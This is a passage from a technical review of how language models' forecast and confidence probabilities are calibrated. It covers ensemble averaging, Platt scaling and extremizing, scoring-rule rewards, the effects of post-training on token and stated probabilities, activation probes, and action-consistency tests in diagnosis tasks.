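Averaging ten runs removes 90% of the noise's contribution, so further runs add little. Averaging does not remove an error that all the runs share. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts from a model they had not yet trained to forecast, the Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.179, but the ECE fell only from 0.110 to 0.107. Random variation therefore explained little of that model's calibration error.

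Averaging can also create compression. With the noise in the first table, the mean of many runs for the 2% event approaches 3.1%. Averaging the log-odds and converting the result back to a probability would give 2%. The difference may matter little in practice, since *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found only a small and inconsistent advantage for averaging log-odds.

Failed runs can distort small probabilities much more. The system in that paper records a failed run as 50%. If four runs return 2% and a fifth fails, the ordinary mean is 11.6%, while averaging the log-odds gives 4.3%. The system also raises any submitted forecast below 2% to 2%.

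Some variation between runs comes from different evidence rather than noise around a fixed judgment. One question in the same paper asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. Five runs gave an average of 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. One run gave 28% after concluding that the site used static map images, which somebody would have to edit by hand. The other four missed this point, and the name did not appear in time. The average was more accurate than most of the runs but less accurate than the run with the best argument.

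### Stretching forecasts away from 50%

Platt scaling corrects a forecast p by changing its log-odds:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b

The intercept b raises or lowers every forecast by multiplying its odds by the same factor. If b is zero, the slope a moves forecasts away from 50% when it is above 1, which forecasters call extremizing, and toward 50% when it is below 1. A fitted slope above 1 therefore suggests that the original forecasts were compressed, and one below 1 suggests that they were too extreme.

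| Original forecast | Slope 0.6 | Slope √3 (about 1.73) | Slope 2.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8% | 0.12% | 0.015% |
| 10% | 21% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 38% | 19% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A slope of 1.58 would turn 10% into 3%, the correction needed when events reported at 10% happen 3% of the time.

*AIA Forecaster* concluded that language models hedge toward 50%, for example by reporting 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%, and suggested post-training as the likely cause. Applying a slope of √3 to the mean of ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The paper took this slope from theoretical work by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, partly to avoid tailoring the correction to the test questions. A slope of 2.27 fitted those questions best but improved the score only slightly more. Platt scaling fitted to a different set of forecasting questions lowered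 the score to 0.1104, a little over half the improvement from √3.

The theory behind √3 concerns combining forecasters who have different information. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two analysts find independent clues that each triple the odds. Each analyst correctly reports 75%. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds by nine and report 90%, but the average of the two reports is 75%. A slope of 2, which doubles the average's log-odds, corrects it to 90%. The average is too cautious even though both analysts assessed their own evidence correctly.

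Human forecasts show the same effect. On the same benchmark, the best slope for the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was 1.72. Compression in a combined forecast is therefore not evidence of a problem specific to language models.

The improvement is also little evidence about how well recalibration works for rare events. Most of it came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, where a change of several points has a large effect on the Brier score. A slope of √3 turns a 2% forecast into about 0.12%, or 1 in 850, but the Brier score would barely change, whichever forecast was closer to the truth.

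The paper gives examples of hedging in the model's written reasoning. One question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model used the 14 years the record had stood to estimate a 0.13% chance of him losing it in any given week, or about 0.6% over the month. It then raised the estimate to 3% to allow for the Paris Olympics and for changes to the Wikipedia page used to settle the question. Some increase was reasonable, since swimmers break records more often at major competitions. The rest may have been too cautious, but it arose during the reasoning, so a different response scale might not have removed it.

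In another example, the model found that bond indices of a certain kind rise in about 61% of months, and it gave a 60% chance that one of them would rise over a month. Without better evidence, that is a sensible forecast. The index did rise, but a single outcome cannot show that 60% was too low.

### Why the same slope made other forecasts worse

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, co-written by one of the AIA Forecaster researchers, applied the slope of √3 to GPT-5.1's forecasts, and their Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

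Noise may explain much of the difference. In one place, an appendix describes the corrected forecasts as ensemble means, but the formal definition and the uncorrected score both refer to single runs. Near 50%, the correction's slope of √3 triples the variance of small differences between runs. If runs in that range vary by the average amount for GPT-5.1, the correction raises the noise's contribution to the Brier score from about 0.011 to 0.033. For AIA Forecaster's ten-run mean, the same calculation gives a rise from about 0.0005 to 0.0014.

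A correction in the opposite direction, pulling each GPT-5.1 forecast toward the average for a group of related questions, improved the Brier score by 0.9%, which gives some support to this explanation. Averaging several runs and then extremizing the mean might also have helped, but the paper does not report that combination.

AIA Forecaster also used a different model, OpenAI's o3, and its questions were from July 2024, while GPT-5.1's were from May to July 2026. GPT-5.1's prompt included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence. If the warning had made the forecasts more cautious, extremizing should have helped more, so the warning is unlikely to explain the worse result.

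The mix of questions can also change which correction works. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tested a version of Platt scaling that adds a separate offset for each of nine question sources. The share of questions that resolve "yes" differs greatly between sources. In the benchmark's data, questions about whether a swimming world record would still stand almost always resolved "yes", while those about whether a conflict measure would increase tenfold almost never did. An offset raises or lowers all forecasts from a source, so it can correct forecasts that are too high on average but cannot correct compression on both sides of 50%.

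The evidence that separate offsets are necessary is weak. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 1.48 points, and separate offsets raised it by 1.80. The Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither method produced a clear overall gain. The system's underconfidence on the economic series from DBnomics also provides little evidence about language models, because the system answers those questions with a simple statistical method instead of the language model.

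The Kimi tests also suggest that recalibration helps less when the model has better information, because its initial estimate has less error to correct. When the prompt included the current market price or crowd forecast, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by only 0.72 points, about half as much as it did without them.

### When forecasts are too extreme

Other studies have found overconfident forecasts, which require a slope below 1 to correct. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) collected stated probabilities from seven models on 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The models gave one forecast per question, using only what they had learned in training.

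The study introduces a correction, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. A small language model takes the question and the original forecast as input and outputs a distribution over the event's possible probabilities. This distribution is built from beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The corrected forecast is the mean of this distribution. The training data included the outcomes of past questions and the spread of human forecasts on them. The table shows four of the seven models.

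| Model | Brier, original | Brier, Platt | Brier, calibrator | ECE, original | ECE, Platt | ECE, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.137 | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.050 |

The calibrator removed between 59% and 74% of the ECE for these models. But 83% of the test questions resolved "no", and a forecaster who answered 17% every time would get a Brier score of 0.141, better than any of the models scored before recalibration. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning that most questions on these platforms resolve "no". The calibrator also improved discrimination slightly, raising Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742, so it did more than lower every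 forecast.

Extremizing can also look better than it is when a high share of questions resolve "no". If most forecasts are below 50% and too high on average, a slope above 1 lowers them and improves the score even if the model isn't hedging. In a related result, Dai and colleagues found that deliberately making the human forecasts used in training more extreme, or lowering them all by ten points, sometimes improved the calibrator, which they attributed to the many questions that resolved "no". With a fixed slope and no intercept, as in AIA Forecaster, a better score doesn't show whether the forecasts were compressed or simply too high.

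Corrections learned on one set of questions may fail on another. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, Platt scaling increased Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator reduced it to 0.059. Platt scaling applies the same correction to every 10% forecast, whereas the calibrator can adjust its correction to the question.

The study's version of Platt scaling also uses the probability instead of its log-odds. It therefore treats forecasts of 0.1% and 1% as almost identical, and its slope can't be compared with √3.

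Together, the studies suggest that single forecasts made without current information tend to be too extreme, while averages of several well-informed forecasts tend to be too cautious. GPT-5.1's single forecasts with web search fall in between. No study has varied the model, the number of runs, the information and the questions separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Scoring rules as training rewards

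Researchers can also train a model to give better probabilities instead of correcting them afterwards. Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules as training rewards for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. All five are proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true judgment. For each question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

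Proper scoring rules all have the same best report but penalise errors differently. The Brier score penalises reporting 10% for an event with a 2% chance as much as reporting 54% for one with a 46% chance. The logarithmic score penalises the first error about four times as much as the second. The Beta(8,8) score puts most of its weight near 50%, so it penalises the first error thousands of times less than the second. The Beta(2,8) score puts more weight on low probabilities, and the spherical score's weighting changes more gradually across the scale.

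The training set had 7,076 questions based on news events. The table shows results on 965 others, with five forecasts per question. Higher logarithmic scores are better.

| Training reward | Logarithmic score | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
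| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score. Beta(8,8) improved calibration least, as we might expect from a reward that hardly distinguishes 2% from 10%.

To find out where the improvements came from, Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model that divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the part that doesn't. The next table shows how much each part contributed to the reduction in Brier score, as a percentage of the original model's score. A negative number means the change in that part made the score worse.

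| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias contributed most to the improvement for four of the five rewards, and tied with increased information for the fifth, Beta(8,8). Only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the original model. The original model's forecasts were therefore probably too high on average, which is a different error from compression toward 50%. The decomposition has no separate term for compression, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from correcting that error.

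The main comparison used only one training run per reward, and some of its differences disappeared when the researchers trained the model three times with each reward. The average AUROC was then 0.7395 for both the logarithmic and Brier rewards, so the Brier reward no longer had an advantage in discrimination. The logarithmic reward still had a lower average ECE, at 0.043 against 0.066. The Brier reward again produced more information, and the logarithmic reward less noise.

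The study also covers only one model and one dataset, which the forecasting company Lightning Rod Labs built with its own software. Three of the five authors work there. During training, the model wrote about seven times as much text per answer with the Beta(8,8) reward as with the spherical reward, so the two conditions differed in the amount of reasoning as well as the scoring rule.

Rewarding a model based on outcomes can change both its judgment and its reporting, so training does not show which caused the original errors. An increase in information suggests better use of the evidence. If bias falls, the model may have learned how rarely such events happen, or it may have stopped inflating the numbers it wrote.

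### Rational caution and compression

A cautious forecast can be correct given the available evidence. Suppose half the events in a set have a 3% chance of happening and the other half have a 17% chance, but the forecaster cannot tell them apart. The forecaster should then report 10% for every event, and about 10% of them will happen.

Recalibration can't improve these forecasts, because any function that turns 10% into 3% does so for every event. Extremizing with a slope of √3 would change every report to 2.2% and worsen the expected Brier score by about 0.006. But if the forecaster can tell the events apart and the response format turns 3% into 10% and 17% into 30%, recalibration can recover both original judgments.

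A fitted slope reliably above 1, with an intercept to allow for forecasts that are too high or too low on average, is therefore evidence against purely rational caution in a single forecast. Such a slope means that researchers can correct the distortion by recalibrating, but they cannot determine from recalibration alone whether it arose in the judgment or in the report. If the forecast is a mean of several runs, the slope may also reflect the averaging, so researchers should fit it to the single runs as well.

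## Token probabilities before and after post-training

Recalibration can correct a model's probabilities without showing where the errors came from. Comparing a model before and after post-training gives some evidence of their source, because pretraining and post-training have different objectives. A base model has only learned to predict the next token. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

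### Why next-word prediction rewards calibration

Next-token training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a base model gives its main answer 70% on a group of questions, but the text contains that answer only 60% of the time. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the average penalty is 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% reduces the penalty to 0.673, and no other probability gives a lower penalty.

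Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. They assume that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. This adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can tell, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a long maths problem.

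The argument applies to the probabilities a model assigns to answers, not to the numbers it writes about its confidence. A base model completing the text "Confidence:" has been trained to predict what a person would write there. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver et al., 2024) points out that most people are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, so a model that imitated them perfectly would be too.

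### Why post-training need not preserve it

Reinforcement learning rewards whole answers. Suppose a model assigns one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and these match how often each is right. Sampling in those proportions gives a right answer 58% of the time, while always choosing the first answer gives one 70% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the first answer's token probability toward 100%, although that answer is right only 70% of the time.

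Many methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting distribution, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove it. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results. With average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 and a β of 0.2, the first answer rises from 70% to about 95%.

Grading rules can add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which makes guessing the better strategy.

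Supervised instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, uses the same penalty as pretraining, so Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts that it harms calibration less. In their comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base and supervised versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. Both findings can be true because supervised training calibrates a model to its training examples, which may differ from the test data.

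### From the early evidence to current models

The early evidence came from Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which plotted calibration before and after post-training. Base models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made calibration worse. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites both works as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can "collapse" a model's output distribution. In its own comparison, the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to rewording than the base version.

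Nakkiran and colleagues tested the pattern more widely, across over 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. They sampled 50 answers per question, used another model to group answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

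Step-by-step reasoning also worsened the base models' calibration on maths problems, but by making them underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, even when it appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

Two studies from August 2026 compared token probabilities with the probabilities models stated. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe) tested three matched pairs of models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows average ECE. The range in the first row is across different prompts.

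| Models | Token, base | Token, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 models (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.12–0.14 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Proskurina and colleagues) | 0.043 | 0.151 | 0.451 | 0.332 |
| Mistral-7B (same study) | 0.049 | 0.159 | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (same study) | 0.054 | 0.086 | 0.245 | 0.160 |

Token probabilities became less calibrated after post-training in all the studies. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average token probability of the chosen answer rose from about 0.6 to 0.88, but accuracy did not improve.

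Results for stated probabilities differ between studies, probably because the base models started from different levels. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, post-training raised average stated confidence in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but ECE fell in six and rose in three. On easy science questions, Llama's accuracy stayed at 82% while its stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%, so a large underestimate became a small overestimate. On MMLU, its confidence rose from 48% to 92% but its accuracy only from 64% to 68%, and ECE increased.

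Zhang and colleagues' prompts may have made their base models look better calibrated, because they included two worked examples with confidence ratings of 4 to 6 out of 10. If the examples pulled the base models' ratings toward the middle, they also pulled them toward the models' accuracy, which was roughly 55–70%. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, agree with Proskurina and colleagues. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened the calibration of internal scores and consistently improved that of stated confidence, though stated confidence remained the worst calibrated of the measures they compared.

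### Correcting a model with its own base version

If post-training worsens the calibration of token probabilities, the base model may help restore it. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this without using correct answers. The method assumes that the base model is calibrated and looks for contradictions between the two models' probabilities.

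In one example, the post-trained model gives an event a probability of 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. The base model always gives 50%. If the base model is calibrated, the event happens half the time, so the post-trained model's average is too low. The smallest correction that raises this average to 50%, measured by squared distance, changes 10% to 20% and 70% to 80%. This lowers the expected Brier score by 0.01 as long as the true frequencies in the two halves average 50%.

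For language models, the method collects the base and post-trained models' answers and token-based confidence on unlabelled questions. It then finds the smallest change to the post-trained model's reports that could be consistent with a calibrated base model. Once the correction is fitted, the base model is no longer needed. The next table gives the ECE on MMLU-Redux (a cleaned version of MMLU) and CommonsenseQA. The last column shows temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature using the correct answers.

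| Model and test | Base | Post-trained | Corrected without answers | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
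| Ministral-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

The method removed between 47% and 87% of the ECE with almost no change in accuracy. Fitting a single temperature also removed most of the ECE in five of the six cases. Much of the damage was therefore to the scale of the token probabilities, as the reward argument predicts.

Post-training may do more than change the scale of token probabilities. For Llama on MMLU-Redux, the base model's Brier score of 0.157 implies a resolution of at least 0.069. The post-trained model's score was 0.187 even after temperature scaling, which implies a resolution of only about 0.02. Its token probabilities therefore separated right from wrong answers less well than the base model's, and rescaling cannot restore that separation. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved discrimination, so the loss is not universal.

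### Hard questions and easy questions

Overconfidence also depends on difficulty. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 post-trained models on six question sets. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

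In LifeEval, one of the sets, the model receives a person's sex and minimum age and guesses the age at death. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from actuarial tables. For a margin of one year, the models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2%, compared with a correct figure of 9.6%. For 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, compared with 92.0%.

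Noise can create part of this pattern, because it pulls average reports away from 0% and 100%. The table shows what would happen if the models judged the probabilities correctly but reported them with random noise in log-odds. It treats all questions with the same margin as equally likely to succeed, which is a simplification.

| Correct probability | Average report, noise of 1 | Average report, noise of 2 | Actual average report |
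|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 13% | 20% | 34.2% |
| 92.0% | 89% | 82% | 80.5% |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 explains about 3 points at each end. A standard deviation of 2 explains most of the underconfidence but less than half of the overconfidence. That is also a lot of noise, since it would often turn a judgment of 10% into 1.5% or 45%.

Default answers fit the data better. A model that always wrote 80% would be 70 points too high with the one-year margin and 12 points too low with the 20-year margin. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, whose average confidence was 80%, scored 0.996. The six chat models averaged 0.73 and the five reasoning models only 0.17. The reasoning models' reports had an average correlation of 0.94 with the correct probabilities, so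 they can contain little noise.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 12 models, whose confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of about 20 points on standard tasks and 42 on hard ones. Such comparisons can exaggerate the effect if researchers classify questions as hard because models get them wrong. LifeEval avoids this problem because the margin sets the difficulty. But Michael and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show whether post-training causes the effect.

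### Reading confidence from activations

Some researchers bypass the model's output and train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on questions from TriviaQA and tested them on that dataset and three others. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

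| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The EntityQuestions result is impressive because the probe stayed calibrated even though accuracy was far lower than in its training data. The SimpleQA result is less impressive because always forecasting 0% would have given an ECE of 0.066.

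The probe mainly identified which questions the model could answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked them with an AUROC of 0.650, no better than counting how often each answer appeared.

Better calibration from a probe does not prove that the model contained a better estimate that it did not output, because the probe is trained on correct answers that the model never saw. Suppose a model is right on 90% of geography questions and 40% of sports questions, but outputs 80% confidence on both. Its activations differ between the two subjects, so a probe can learn to output 90% and 40%. The model may represent the subject of a question without representing its error rate on that subject. In that case, the 40% comes from the labels used to train the probe. Kapoor and colleagues also found that models can learn to predict whether other models'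 answers are right without access to those models' activations, so this prediction does not require access to a model's own estimate.

Some of a probe's advantage is ordinary recalibration. Sarfati and colleagues found that the best probe on the forecasting model Eternis-Forecaster 8B had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for stated probabilities. But the AUROCs were almost identical (0.756 and 0.758), so the probe may only have learned a better scale. On maths problems, stated confidence from a model trained to report it had a lower ECE than the probe after recalibration (0.125 against 0.143), though the probe discriminated better than any other measure. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise found that Platt scaling generally gave output-based scores a lower ECE than probes, while a linear probe kept a slightly better Brier score.

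A gain in AUROC is stronger evidence that the stated probability was missing information. For GLM-4.5-Air, Sarfati and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probability. The advantage remained when they excluded runs in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. Even so, the information may have been present in the activations without affecting the model's behaviour. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) similarly warns that a probe can detect an internal state without predicting behaviour.

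Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models hold a good probability estimate but fail to report it. They trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence, and found that the probes' directions in activation space were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The two signals could still be correlated, because if two activations nearly always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first will give similar outputs to one that reads only the second, even though their directions are perpendicular.

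Their intervention is more informative. Adding the confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised its stated confidence on maths problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered confidence to 18%. The model therefore uses something along that direction when it states its confidence. Showing that the model also has a usable estimate of its accuracy would require a similar test of the accuracy direction, such as checking whether changing that direction alters which bets the model accepts.

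### What a gap between stated and token probabilities means

Calibration scores for token probabilities and stated probabilities may measure different things. Better-calibrated token probabilities therefore may not show that a model has a good estimate and misreports it, although researchers sometimes draw that conclusion.

One reason is that a model spreads token probability over different wordings of the same answer, as with the synonyms for "Yes" in the *Fight Club* example. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 50%, "It's Paris" with 20%, "The capital of France is Paris" with 20%, and "Lyon" with 10%. The model names Paris 90% of the time. If it stated a confidence of 90%, that would be 40 points above the probability of the exact reply "Paris", without any misreporting.

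Grouping answers by meaning removes this difference. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models were well calibrated whether they answered in a word or a sentence, even though a sentence allows many more wordings. The scoring context can also change a token probability, and written reasoning can make it almost meaningless. Michael and colleagues note that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability it then gives "C" mostly reflects that sentence.

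Multiple-choice questions without written reasoning avoid most of these problems, but large gaps remain. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 85% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.016, yet its average stated confidence was 27%. Different wordings cannot explain this gap. The stated confidence did not reflect the good estimate of accuracy in the output distribution. This is strong evidence of an elicitation artifact, though it comes from a base model that had not been trained to answer questions about its confidence.

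A gap between token and stated probabilities is harder to interpret in post-trained models because reinforcement learning can push token probabilities toward 100% for any answer the model prefers. If a model always gives an answer it judges 80% likely, it could correctly state 80% even though the token probability is near 100%. Michael and colleagues' limited comparison fits this account because token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models tended to be higher than stated ones and slightly less calibrated.

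A smaller difference in ECE between stated and token probabilities does not necessarily mean better calibration. It shrank after post-training in eight of Proskurina and colleagues' nine comparisons, but token probabilities became less calibrated in all eight, and stated probabilities also did in two of them.

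## Choices and bets as a check on stated probabilities

Token probabilities are a poor check on stated probabilities because they can be wrong for other reasons. Another way to check is to look at the model's choices, which don't require it to write a probability.

Choices are hard to interpret because the probability threshold behind them depends on preferences. If missing a disease is r times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the test is worthwhile at any probability above 1/(r + 1), which is 10% when r is 9 and about 3% when r is 30. Suppose a model states a 5% probability of disease and orders the test. It may judge the disease more likely than it stated, or it may give more weight to a missed disease than the researcher assumed. Researchers can look for behaviour that no preferences could explain, or set the payoffs themselves.

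### A test that allows for any preferences

Yamin and colleagues looked for behaviour that no preferences could explain. They tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5, the last with both minimal and high reasoning, on four diagnosis tasks covering structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They gave each model 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. They asked for the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and in another asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. Using separate conversations kept the model from choosing an action to match a number it had just written. They then converted the replies about decisions into three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

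Let p be the stated probability, a the action, and θ the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the condition. If p is the belief behind the action, then

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

In words, the action should carry no extra information about the outcome, because any evidence that affects the action should already have affected p.

As an invented example of a violation, suppose a model states 10% for 100 patients.

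| Action | Patients | Patients with the disease | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the disease | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Rule it out | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

Ten of the 100 patients have the disease, so the stated probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated. But the model acts differently on patients given that same probability, and its actions help predict who has the disease. Predicting 10% for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.09. Predicting 40% or 2.5%, depending on the model's action, lowers the error by 25%, to 0.0675. Yamin and colleagues use this kind of reduction to measure the size of a violation.

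The second condition is that actions should shift consistently as the stated probability rises. Let q_a(p) be the share of cases in which the model takes action a after stating p. Let d_a be the value of that action when the patient has the condition minus its value when the patient doesn't. Then, whenever p is less than p′,

Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

With only two actions, the share of positive diagnoses must move in one direction as the stated probability rises. No fixed preferences could explain shares of 10%, 60%, and 30% at stated probabilities of 20%, 50%, and 80%, respectively.

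Neither condition requires the researchers to know the model's preferences. A strong aversion to missed disease would produce more positive diagnoses, but it would apply equally to all patients with the same p, so it could not link the action to the outcome among them. For the second condition, the researchers count a violation only if no value of d_a fits. Both conditions also allow the model to choose partly at random.

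The remaining assumption is that the value of an action depends only on the action and the outcome. Without it, a researcher could explain anything by supposing that the model prefers whatever it did with each patient. Wilder makes the general point in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences. But the assumption could also fail when the model's preferences are not bizarre. A model might follow a guideline to diagnose older patients more readily while its stated probabilities give too little weight to age. Its actions would then carry information that its stated probabilities lack, even if those probabilities matched its judgments.

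### What the diagnosis tests found

The table shows results averaged over the four tasks. A positive margin in the last column means that actions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose.

| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | 95% confidence interval | Consistency margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 0.063 |
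| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 0.074 |

A statistical test rejected the first condition in all 16 combinations of model and task, but most of the violations were small. The largest were in heart disease, where adding the action reduced the error by an average of 16%, and in Llama's diabetes diagnoses, where the reduction was about 30%. For the other three models on diabetes, it was below 1%. Nine combinations clearly satisfied the second condition, and six were compatible with a weaker version of it. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the second condition.

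Rounding alone could cause these failures, so they do not show that the models had a better probability and did not state it. For example, a model might write 10% whether its judgment is 8% or 12%, but diagnose the disease only when its judgment is above 10%. Its diagnoses would then differ between patients with the same stated probability. Noise in the stated probabilities has the same effect. When a model was asked repeatedly about the same patient, its answers had an average standard deviation of 9 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The analysis treats each repetition separately, and averaging the five answers first might have removed part of the violation.

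After Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities, their measure of the leftover link between action and outcome rose in 15 of the 16 combinations instead of falling. This is unsurprising, because recalibration cannot separate patients with the same stated probability, and the method they used can also merge neighbouring probabilities.

A more serious limitation is that the test can detect lost information but not an error of scale, such as compression. A model that always states 10% when it judges 3%, and 20% when it judges 10%, meets both conditions, because each report still corresponds to a single judgment and higher reports still go with higher judgments.

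### Bets with known payoffs

Detecting compression requires known payoffs. Smolin and Wilder described the same decisions as a probability threshold, as a statement of how much worse one error is than the other, and as a bet. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should make the same choice in all three versions. They used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33%, and estimated the stated probability at which each model typically switched from one action to the other.

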